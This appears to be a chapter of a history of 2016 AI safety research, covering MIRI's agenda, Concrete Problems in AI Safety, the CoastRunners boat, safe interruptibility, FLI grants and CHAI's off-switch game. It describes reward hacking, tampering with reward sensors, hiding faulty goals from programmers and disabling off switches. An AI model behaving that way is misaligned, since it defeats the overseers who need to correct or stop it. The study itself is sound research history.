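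MIRI published its research plan, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), in July. It gave the example of a system asked to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The operators would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible treatments, but not with one that covered the planet with robotic laboratories and damaged the biosphere. A more capable system could make this problem worse because it would be better at finding loopholes in its instructions. A system that understood that its programmers would repair a faulty goal would also have a reason to hide the fault.

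The paper proposed eight problems:

1. **Inductive ambiguity identification**: getting a system to notice when its training data don't settle a case, and to ask a person. In a well-known parable, a network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.
2. **Robust human imitation**: training a system to do a difficult task as a person would do it.
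3. **Informed oversight**: training a system to act in ways that help a human overseer judge its work.
4. **Generalizable environmental goals**: defining goals in terms of the state of the world instead of the system's sensor readings.
5. **Conservative concepts**: learning categories that leave out odd cases. A cooking robot that is unsure whether cats count as food should assume that they don't.
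6. **Impact measures**: penalising side effects, so that a system prefers plans that change little else.
7. **Mild optimization**: getting a system to stop once it has done a job well enough. The machine that endlessly recounts its million paperclips lacks this property.
8. **Averting instrumental incentives**: removing a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

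The first three reduce risk by keeping people involved in decisions, which makes the systems somewhat less autonomous. The other five are meant for systems that act without supervision. MIRI hoped that several partial solutions together would justify more confidence than any one of them, and that some would still work if others proved impossible. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", much stronger than machine-learning researchers usually aimed for. But the paper lists questions and suggests ways to tackle them, and MIRI had done little of that work by the end of the year.

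### MIRI's own scorecard

Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area, and the institute later graded itself against his predictions:

| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 actual | 2016 predicted | 2016 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | modest | sizable | sizable | sizable |
| Decision theory | modest | modest | modest | modest |
| Vingean reflection | modest | modest | limited | modest to strong |
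| Error tolerance | modest | limited | modest | limited |
| Value specification | limited | limited | modest | weak to modest |

Vingean reflection went better than predicted because logical induction turned out to help with it. The two areas that fell short in 2016, error tolerance and value specification, were the main focus of the machine-learning programme. MIRI explained that this work was at an early stage and that staff had spent much of the year writing papers. Soares counted the time spent writing papers among MIRI's main mistakes. Taylor and Critch, who were assigned to the machine-learning programme, also co-wrote *Logical Induction*, so the older programme still took up some of their time.

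The scorecard is unusually candid, but it is weak evidence of how much MIRI achieved. MIRI graded its own work and did not define "modest" or "sizable". Soares said he had made the 2016 predictions early in the year, but MIRI published them only in August, after it already had its result on logical uncertainty. The two disappointing grades are the most credible, since MIRI had no reason to understate its progress.

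### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment came from a funder. Open Philanthropy examined five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on getting a proof-checking program to reason about its own proofs
- an unpublished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on how best to estimate quantities that are too expensive to compute
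- *Inductive Coherence*, a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relations between statements
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a method for learning statistical patterns such as the frequency of digits
- logical induction, still unpublished, which grew out of an attempt to combine the aims of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*.

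Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the first four results. Eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, also reviewed them. Christiano and Daniel Dewey heard a presentation of logical induction and reviewed it, but no outsiders reviewed it because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

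Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the clear exception. Its external reviewer estimated, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. Both of the paper's internal reviewers doubted that the problem would matter for real AI systems. One rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it less promising than usual.

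Open Philanthropy summarised the advisers' view by comparing all the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. They also strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

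The comparison with a student is harsh, but it doesn't apply to all of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff and had wanted to avoid work done jointly with Christiano, its own adviser. Logical induction, which MIRI considered its best result, received the least scrutiny. The objection about relevance is more serious, because MIRI could not answer it by proving better theorems.

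Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its judgement, partly because few people were qualified to assess the work and Christiano, who had thought about the problems longest, tended to be the most favourable. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001 and with bringing other people into the field. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject, and it worried that only Taylor had much practical experience with machine learning.

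Before the reviews, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this was probably true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a poor review was only weak evidence about the quality of the research. But donors would then have no independent way to tell good work from bad, at least until MIRI had built up what Soares called a track record of solving such problems or failing to.

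In his published reply, Soares conceded that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone, and said they were valuable because they led to logical induction. He defended the work on self-reference against the objection that real systems will use rules of thumb instead of proofs. He argued that if the ideal a rule of thumb approximates doesn't work, the rule of thumb probably won't work well either. He traced most of the disagreement to two questions, which none of the five results could settle. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

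Some donors took a more favourable view. MIRI raised about $2.29 million in 2016, 44% more than in 2015. It credited recommendations from Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI. Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's review, also recommended MIRI to donors.

Open Philanthropy also increased its funding in 2017, to almost as much per year as the larger grant it had decided against in 2016. It attributed the increase partly to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding.

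## What were Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind doing about safety?

Open Philanthropy's main doubt about MIRI was whether its mathematics would matter for systems built with deep learning. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind built such systems and could test safety ideas on them, but very few did. Farquhar estimated that the three groups together had roughly four to seven full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016.

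The few safety researchers at these labs mattered because they worked beside the people most likely to build advanced AI, who could adopt a safety technique if it worked. They also had a standing among machine-learning researchers that philosophers and independent institutes lacked. Their two best-known papers came out in June 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed research problems, and "Safely Interruptible Agents" proved a mathematical result about switching machines off.

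### Five problems and a cleaning robot

While working on speech recognition, Dario Amodei of Google Brain had noticed that a neural network could be almost as accurate as a person and still fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. A recogniser that did very well on clear recordings of American speakers did terribly on accented or noisy speech. Google's photo app had labelled black people as gorillas, partly because of gaps in its training data. In an interview that August (Conn's *Transcript*, 2016), Amodei said that existing research on such failures was scattered across unconnected parts of the literature. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study the kinds of system that people were already building.

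Six researchers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Christiano had an FLI grant and did a small part of his work at OpenAI, where he had just become an intern, according to MIRI (2016).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that can result from designing an AI system badly. An accident can happen because the designers chose the wrong objective, because the right objective is impractical to check often, or because the system learned from too little experience or the wrong kind. The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

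*Negative side effects* occur when an objective covers one task and leaves out everything else. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. Designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything the robot shouldn't break.

They might instead penalise change in general, by subtracting from the reward some measure of how far the room's current state is from its starting state. But people also change things in the room, so the robot would have a reason to stop them. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying something heavy.

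Another idea was to penalise a robot for having influence, even if it doesn't use it, so that it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure, called empowerment, is roughly the amount of information about the future that an agent can determine by its choice of actions. But this can understate an agent's influence. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to smash the vase now so that it no longer has the option later.

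*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not want. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. The amount of bleach a robot uses might be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the way a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the objective.

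"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that it would be particularly difficult to prevent a machine from tampering with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward. If a person supplies the reward, the machine has a reason to coerce or harm that person. Designers could cap the reward to discourage strategies that are unlikely to succeed but would pay off enormously, but a cleaning robot could still shut off its camera to avoid seeing a mess. They could also plant a weakness as a trip wire and stop any system that exploits it, though a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and cheat in another way.

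*Scalable oversight* concerns objectives that take a lot of time or effort to check. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but asking everyone in the office about every object would make it impractical. The paper suggested training systems that see their reward only occasionally and otherwise rely on signs of it that are easier to check. If the true reward is a person's verdict after a detailed inspection, the robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the verdict, and later that visible dirt usually predicts the answer. As a first experiment, the paper proposed giving an agent its reward in a random 10% of attempts at a simple task, to see whether it could learn nearly as fast as usual.

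*Safe exploration* is a problem for any system that learns by trial and error, because it has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. The robot should experiment with mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers who train robot helicopters program them to climb automatically when they get too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. More general methods include practising in simulation and exploring only where the system could recover from its worst possible action. Researchers had already studied this problem more than the other four.

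*Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. A robot that learned its job on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office dog with soap. The paper called for systems that often do well in new conditions and can detect when they are doing badly. The second ability matters because learning systems are often confident when they are wrong. If a program gives a mistaken medical diagnosis with high confidence, a doctor might never review the case.

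### What the paper left out

Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided discussing superintelligence. They thought extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that people could discuss accidents without them. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper reported no new experiments, and it left privacy, fairness, security, deliberate misuse and economic effects to others. It mentioned only in passing whether a machine would let people switch it off, a question MIRI considered central.

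Amodei told Seth Baum of GCRI in an interview that Bostrom's scenarios were what would happen if a system more powerful than people had the problems in the paper. His disagreement with the people who worried about such scenarios was "more tactical". He wanted to guess at a fault, test for it in a real system, and use the result to make a better guess, because science had generally advanced that way.

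This method needs failures that are visible and do little harm. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that reward hacking in the simple systems of 2016 could be "corrected without too much harm" during development, but its remark about trip wires shows doubt that this would always be true. The paper doesn't explain how testing and repair would continue once a system could hide its faults, which was what worried MIRI. MIRI's list of problems overlapped a good deal with the paper's, but the two groups disagreed about how much anyone could learn about a strong system from a weak one's failures.

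People concerned about existential risk were nonetheless enthusiastic. MIRI called the agenda "very promising" in its July newsletter. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), who had co-founded FLI and was then working there, called it a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. Karnofsky (2016), in a post with the same title as the paper, recommended it to anyone who wanted to know whether the risks were tractable. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, a donor's comparison of the field's organisations published in December, called it "arguably the best paper of the year".

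Some of this praise came from people who knew the authors. Karnofsky disclosed that four of the six were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. A better sign of the paper's effect was the reaction of Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a public critic of long-term worries about AI. Amodei recalled that Etzioni had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Etzioni could approve of research on cleaning robots without thinking extinction any more likely, so his remark is little evidence of his view of existential risk. But the paper did address critics' complaint that nobody could say what working on AI safety would involve, because it proposed experiments that a machine-learning researcher could start on.

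### OpenAI's founding

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain to become OpenAI's research director. In its founding announcement, OpenAI argued that human-level AI could greatly benefit or greatly damage society, and that when such AI came within reach, there should be a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone before its own interests. OpenAI also said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work. The announcement did not include a safety research programme.

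Emails that became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 show a more competitive motive. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. In June he proposed a project to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that everyone could benefit from the finished technology without access to the science. Musk agreed. Both sides in the lawsuit had reason to choose emails that helped their case, so the published ones may not be typical. But they show that the founders saw a race with Google as part of the plan from the beginning, and expected to win it safely because they were the right people to do it.

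OpenAI said in the announcement that its backers had committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in its first few years. The figure was partly meant to impress, as Musk had argued in an email that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI later said that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

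Very little of the money went to safety in 2016. Christiano joined OpenAI as an intern around the middle of the year, and Amodei moved there from Google during the summer. When the *Concrete Problems* paper came out, Christiano and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that progress in AI required both making systems smarter and preventing accidents. They acknowledged that many machine-learning researchers still wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Amodei told Baum that he meant to answer that doubt with experiments on real systems, and that several people had asked to work on safety since he joined.

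### The boat that didn't finish

The best-known of these experiments started as an ordinary test of learning software. OpenAI had just built Universe, a system for training agents on existing computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark described what happened in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which OpenAI published on 21 December 2016.

People playing CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round it. The researchers used the score as the agent's reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also be good at racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race,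 but its score was on average about 20% higher than human players'.

The targets are an example of a shaping reward, a smaller reward that guides an agent towards a distant goal. DeepMind (2020), later discussing the same boat, pointed out that the wrong kind of shaping reward changes which strategy is best. A safe kind gives the agent points as it moves towards the goal and takes away the same number as it moves back, so going in a circle gains it nothing. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap and never took any away.

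The boat gave people in the field a better example than the paperclip thought experiment. Nobody had designed the game to make the agent fail, and competent researchers had chosen the reward in good faith. The example supports the claim that a capable learner will exploit a flawed objective. It has no bearing on whether a machine would resist correction, because the agent had no model of its designers, and they could see the problem as soon as they watched it play.

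Two weeks later, Amodei showed the boat again in a talk, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017), alongside demonstrations of safe exploration and distributional shift. OpenAI's safety researchers had therefore begun work on three of the five problems within about half a year of the agenda.

### DeepMind before it had a safety group

DeepMind's interest in safety went back further. Shane Legg, who founded the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, was already building AI when he told readers of LessWrong in 2011 that it was his "number one risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

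Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million, according to Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*. As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. By the start of 2017, Google still hadn't disclosed who sat on the board or what it had decided. The board may have done useful work in private, but outsiders couldn't check, so the agreement is evidence that DeepMind's founders asked for oversight, but not that the board restrained Google.

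The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s *Annual Review 2016* describes weekly meetings between FHI and DeepMind researchers, and monthly seminars on technical safety that alternated between Oxford and London. Their most prominent joint paper was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

### Interrupting a robot without teaching it the wrong lesson

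Orseau and Armstrong started with the example of a robot in a warehouse. It can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips.

Suppose that a robot earns 1 point for carrying in a box and 0.6 for sorting. If its owners interrupt half its trips outside to protect it from rain, those trips earn 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owners still want boxes carried in, but they have accidentally taught the robot to avoid doing it. In a worse case, a robot could learn that it earns more if it disables the button that people use to stop it.

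The paper treats an interruption as a temporary takeover, in which a person or a safety device chooses the agent's actions in place of the agent's own rule. An agent is safely interruptible if these takeovers don't affect what it eventually learns to do when left alone. Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns, as two textbook methods show.

Both methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step the agent has received a reward r and reached a new situation s′, and it moves its old estimate towards a target:

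- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new situation.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

This example leaves out the factor γ, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. Once the robot is outside, it can pick up a box, worth 1 point, or go back in empty-handed, worth nothing. An interruption forces it to go back, and this happens on half the trips. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, so its target is 1 on half the trips and 0 on the rest. Its estimate for going outside settles at about 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. Q-learning uses the best action available, even if the robot was prevented from taking it, so its estimate stays at 1 and the robot keeps going out.

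Q-learning therefore needs no change, provided that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to try everything. Sarsa needs a small change so that, when someone takes over, it calculates its target with an action that the robot's own rule would have chosen instead of the action the robot had to take. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised agent can be made safely interruptible. This agent could learn to act well in any computable environment of a certain kind, but no real computer could run it.

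### The "big red button"

The paper used the phrase "big red button", and journalists loved it. The Future of Humanity Institute counted more than a hundred articles that mentioned the paper. MIRI, where Armstrong was also an associate, described the coverage as "often hyperbolic" and listed pieces by the BBC, Newsweek and others. The Timelines entry for 3 June 2016 describes DeepMind as developing a button "to stop AIs from causing harm", with a guarantee that machines won't learn to resist. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, cited work on making sure people can interrupt an AI system "whenever needed".

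The theorem assumes that people can already take control of the machine, and covers only what the machine learns from being interrupted. It doesn't provide a button or help anyone notice danger in time to press one. It covers certain learning algorithms and leaves open how to treat others that were in common use. It also applies only when people interrupt the machine by forcing its actions. If they instead stop a robot by locking the warehouse door, Q-learning will treat the lock as part of the robot's environment and learn to avoid it like any other obstacle.

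The donor who reviewed the year's papers in December also doubted that the results would prevent an AI system from predicting an interruption and trying to stop it, because they seemed to concern interruptions during training. Bostrom and MIRI worried about a machine that would resist interruption by reasoning from its goal, even if it had never been interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong removed one way a simple learner could acquire a bad habit. The reviewer still listed the work among the most valuable of the year, and thought collaboration with leading AI researchers was worth a great deal in itself.

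### The first DeepMind safety group

By the end of 2016 DeepMind had a team with "AI safety" in its name. Business Insider reported that Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined the team, but couldn't establish when it had started, and DeepMind didn't reply to questions. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard. Leike came from FHI, which had hired him earlier that year and kept him as an associate. Ortega worked on applying information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making.

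Leike's website listed the questions he wanted to answer, including how to design or learn a good objective and how to give agents reasons to act in people's interests. These are similar to the questions about objectives in *Concrete Problems*. Legg, Orseau and Krakovna had all given detailed comments on that paper.

The group soon built small test environments of the kind the paper had suggested. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gave two standard learning agents a visible reward and scored them separately on what the designers wanted. With some tuning, both agents learned to collect the reward quite well, but they did badly on the designers' measure wherever it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this, since neither agent had any mechanism for telling the two apart.

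## What were university computer scientists doing?

Most of the money for technical safety research at universities in 2016 came from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) grants programme. According to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015), FLI published its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, eleven days after the open letter, and asked for outlines by 1 March. It announced the winners on 1 July, and the grants ran from September for up to three years.

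Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, reported that FLI planned to award $6 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Applicants had to focus "not on the standard goal of making AI more capable" but on making it more robust or beneficial. Nearly 300 applied and 37 won. The final total was $7.1 million, including Open Philanthropy's contribution.

### What the grants paid for

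FLI summarised the winning projects in its announcement, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Grouped by subject, the awards were roughly as follows, though several could go in more than one row:

| Subject | Awards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, security and transparency of AI systems | 9 | Thomas Dietterich (coping with the unexpected), Manuela Veloso (robots that explain their decisions) |
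| Learning or following human values | 8 | Stuart Russell, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano |
| Economics, law, weapons and professional ethics | 6 | Michael Webb (tax policy in an automated economy), Heather Roff (human control of weapons) |
| Highly capable or self-modifying systems | 5 | Benya Fallenstein, Bas Steunebrink |
| Forecasting and strategy for advanced AI | 5 | Nick Bostrom, Katja Grace |
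| Conferences and teaching | 4 | Wendell Wallach, Anna Salamon |

Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre at Oxford and Cambridge to study AI policy. The four awards for conferences and teaching came to about $450,000. The other 32 projects shared about $5.1 million, an average of $160,000 each.

Much of this work was on ordinary reliability. André Platzer wanted to extend his software, which proves that moving machines stay within safe limits, to systems that use AI. The software had already helped to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Fuxin Li wanted image-recognition networks to output a confidence level, because imperceptible changes to a picture could make them fail. Michael Wellman studied whether automated traders could destabilise financial markets.

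About ten of the 32 project summaries discuss AI at or above human level. People at institutes that already worked on the risk led four of these projects: Fallenstein at MIRI, Grace at AI Impacts, Seth Baum at GCRI and Owen Cotton-Barratt at FHI. In one of the others, Bart Selman planned to estimate how quickly AI could go from human level to well beyond it, using the theory of how much computation different problems need.

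Steunebrink, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed an alternative to MIRI's work on self-improving systems. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for a system that must prove that each change to itself is safe. Steunebrink's system would make small, reversible changes without proof, test them against experience, and discard those that failed. This avoids the obstacle, but testing can't rule out a change that does harm only in circumstances that haven't come up.

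A count of ten is strict, because some research on present-day systems also bears on advanced ones. Dietterich wanted systems that could detect situations their designers had never thought of, avoid unsafe outcomes before pursuing their goals, and turn to people for help. These abilities would be useful in a hospital, and also in a superintelligence if the method still worked there. By contrast, one paper from Russell's grant seems to break the programme's own rule, because on its face it makes AI more capable. Aijun Bai and Russell found a way to treat similar situations as one, so that a program could look further ahead when choosing its next move. The Future of Life Institute listed the paper among its safety publications as "a significant optimization".

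The donor who compared the field's organisations that December had read more than 26 papers from the programme and doubted that giving to FLI was the best way to fund important research. An anonymous board of AI researchers selected the grants, and much of the money went to shorter-term projects than a donor worried about extinction might choose. The valuable long-term projects were mostly at places like MIRI and FHI, which donors could support directly. The donor concluded that FLI's real achievement was building agreement among AI researchers that safety mattered.

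The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) argued that AI's success had made research on robust and beneficial systems timely, and that there were concrete directions to pursue immediately. FLI planned to start broadly, see which areas looked most promising, and then spend the remaining $4 million on those. By the end of 2016, its grantees had published more than 40 papers, and its grants had funded 15 workshops and five courses.

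A broad programme also brought in people whom a narrow one would have missed. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and another winner, Francesca Rossi, was president of the field's main international conference organisation. Their participation made it easier for younger researchers to work on safety without seeming eccentric. But FLI's count of papers doesn't show how many the same professors would have written anyway. Perhaps they would still have written most of those from the projects on ordinary reliability.

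### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell's project was about machines that learn what people want by observing them. The machines have to allow for human limitations, since people can want to cure cancer without being able to. In August 2016 he launched a much larger effort, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy provided most of its initial funding, and the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California research institute, also contributed.

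AI designers normally build machines to achieve a fixed objective as well as possible. Russell thought this approach was mistaken because people are bad at stating what they want. He and his colleagues hoped to build machines that start out unsure of the right objective and provably converge on it. CHAI was too new in 2016 to have a record, but its central ideas are in two papers that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, wrote that year with Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel.

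### One reward, known only to the human

In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to develop, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward they are seeking, assuming that they act in the best way to earn it.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explained why learning what people want by watching them doesn't solve the alignment problem by itself. A robot that watches someone every morning will learn that the person wants coffee, but it should want the person to get what they want, rather than want coffee for itself. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches also teaches it less than someone who explains the steps and shows it where to find the spare beans.

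Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) therefore treats the problem as a game for two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward:

1. The game starts in some state of the world, with some value of θ (theta), which stands for what the human cares about. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how probable each possible value is.
2. At each step, both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
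3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The world moves to a new state and the players choose again.

The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Both the robot and the human earn more reward if the robot finds out what θ is, which gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach without either being told to.

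In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gets only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. She does better by making one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although a person acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

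A robot that assumes it is watching efficient behaviour will misread a person who is trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot learned which places were valuable by watching a demonstration. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that chose its route to be informative also visited other good places. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from informative routes did significantly better. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment does not show that people teach this way.

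The paper also proved that the robot can play optimally by keeping track of only the current state and its own beliefs about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented an exponentially faster method. A practical difficulty is that the optimal solution requires the human and the robot to coordinate their strategies in advance, and engineers can program only the robot to follow its part.

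### The off-switch game

The other paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), applied the idea to MIRI's problem of corrigibility. A robot with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares and others at MIRI had tried to adjust a robot's goal so that it wouldn't resist, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* proposed making the robot unsure of its goal instead.

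The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait, leaving her to switch it off or let it go ahead. It wants whatever is best for her, but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Suppose it thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which:

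| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human stops the robot only when the action would harm her. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good, so the result is a case of the standard theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker.

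This works only if the robot treats the human's choice as information. If it expects her to cut its power at random half the time, whatever it does, then deferring is worth only 1 and acting at once is worth 2, so the robot disables the switch.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The human knows what the action is worth to her and always chooses correctly. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, and its probabilities are accurate. The game has only one round, and her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

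The assumption about rationality is the easiest to test with numbers. If the human makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot should defer only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot should defer if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

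That is sometimes the right rule. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a very capable machine might judge every adult to be as unfit to switch it off as a toddler, and it might be mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from deferring, Δ, is then

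Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it becomes more valuable to her, E[π′] is the expected value of π′, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to defer if it is very uncertain and her choices track her interests closely, and less if it has a strong opinion and she often overrules it.

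A robot that has no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Extra uncertainty gave them a stronger reason to defer but made them less useful, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumptions that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human error follows a particular pattern, calling them typically unrealistic. It worked out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and found that the choice always depends on just five statistics. This made the theory more general, but it didn't make relying on an irrational human any safer.

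A wrongly specified model is a more serious problem. Suppose the action is really worth −10, but a programming error has left the robot certain it is worth +10. The robot then expects to gain nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and any chance of human error makes acting look better. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot will conclude that she is making a mistake. Uncertainty protects people only from errors the robot considers possible, and the off switch matters most when the designers have made an error they didn't foresee. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues left this problem to future work, and Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) later examined it.

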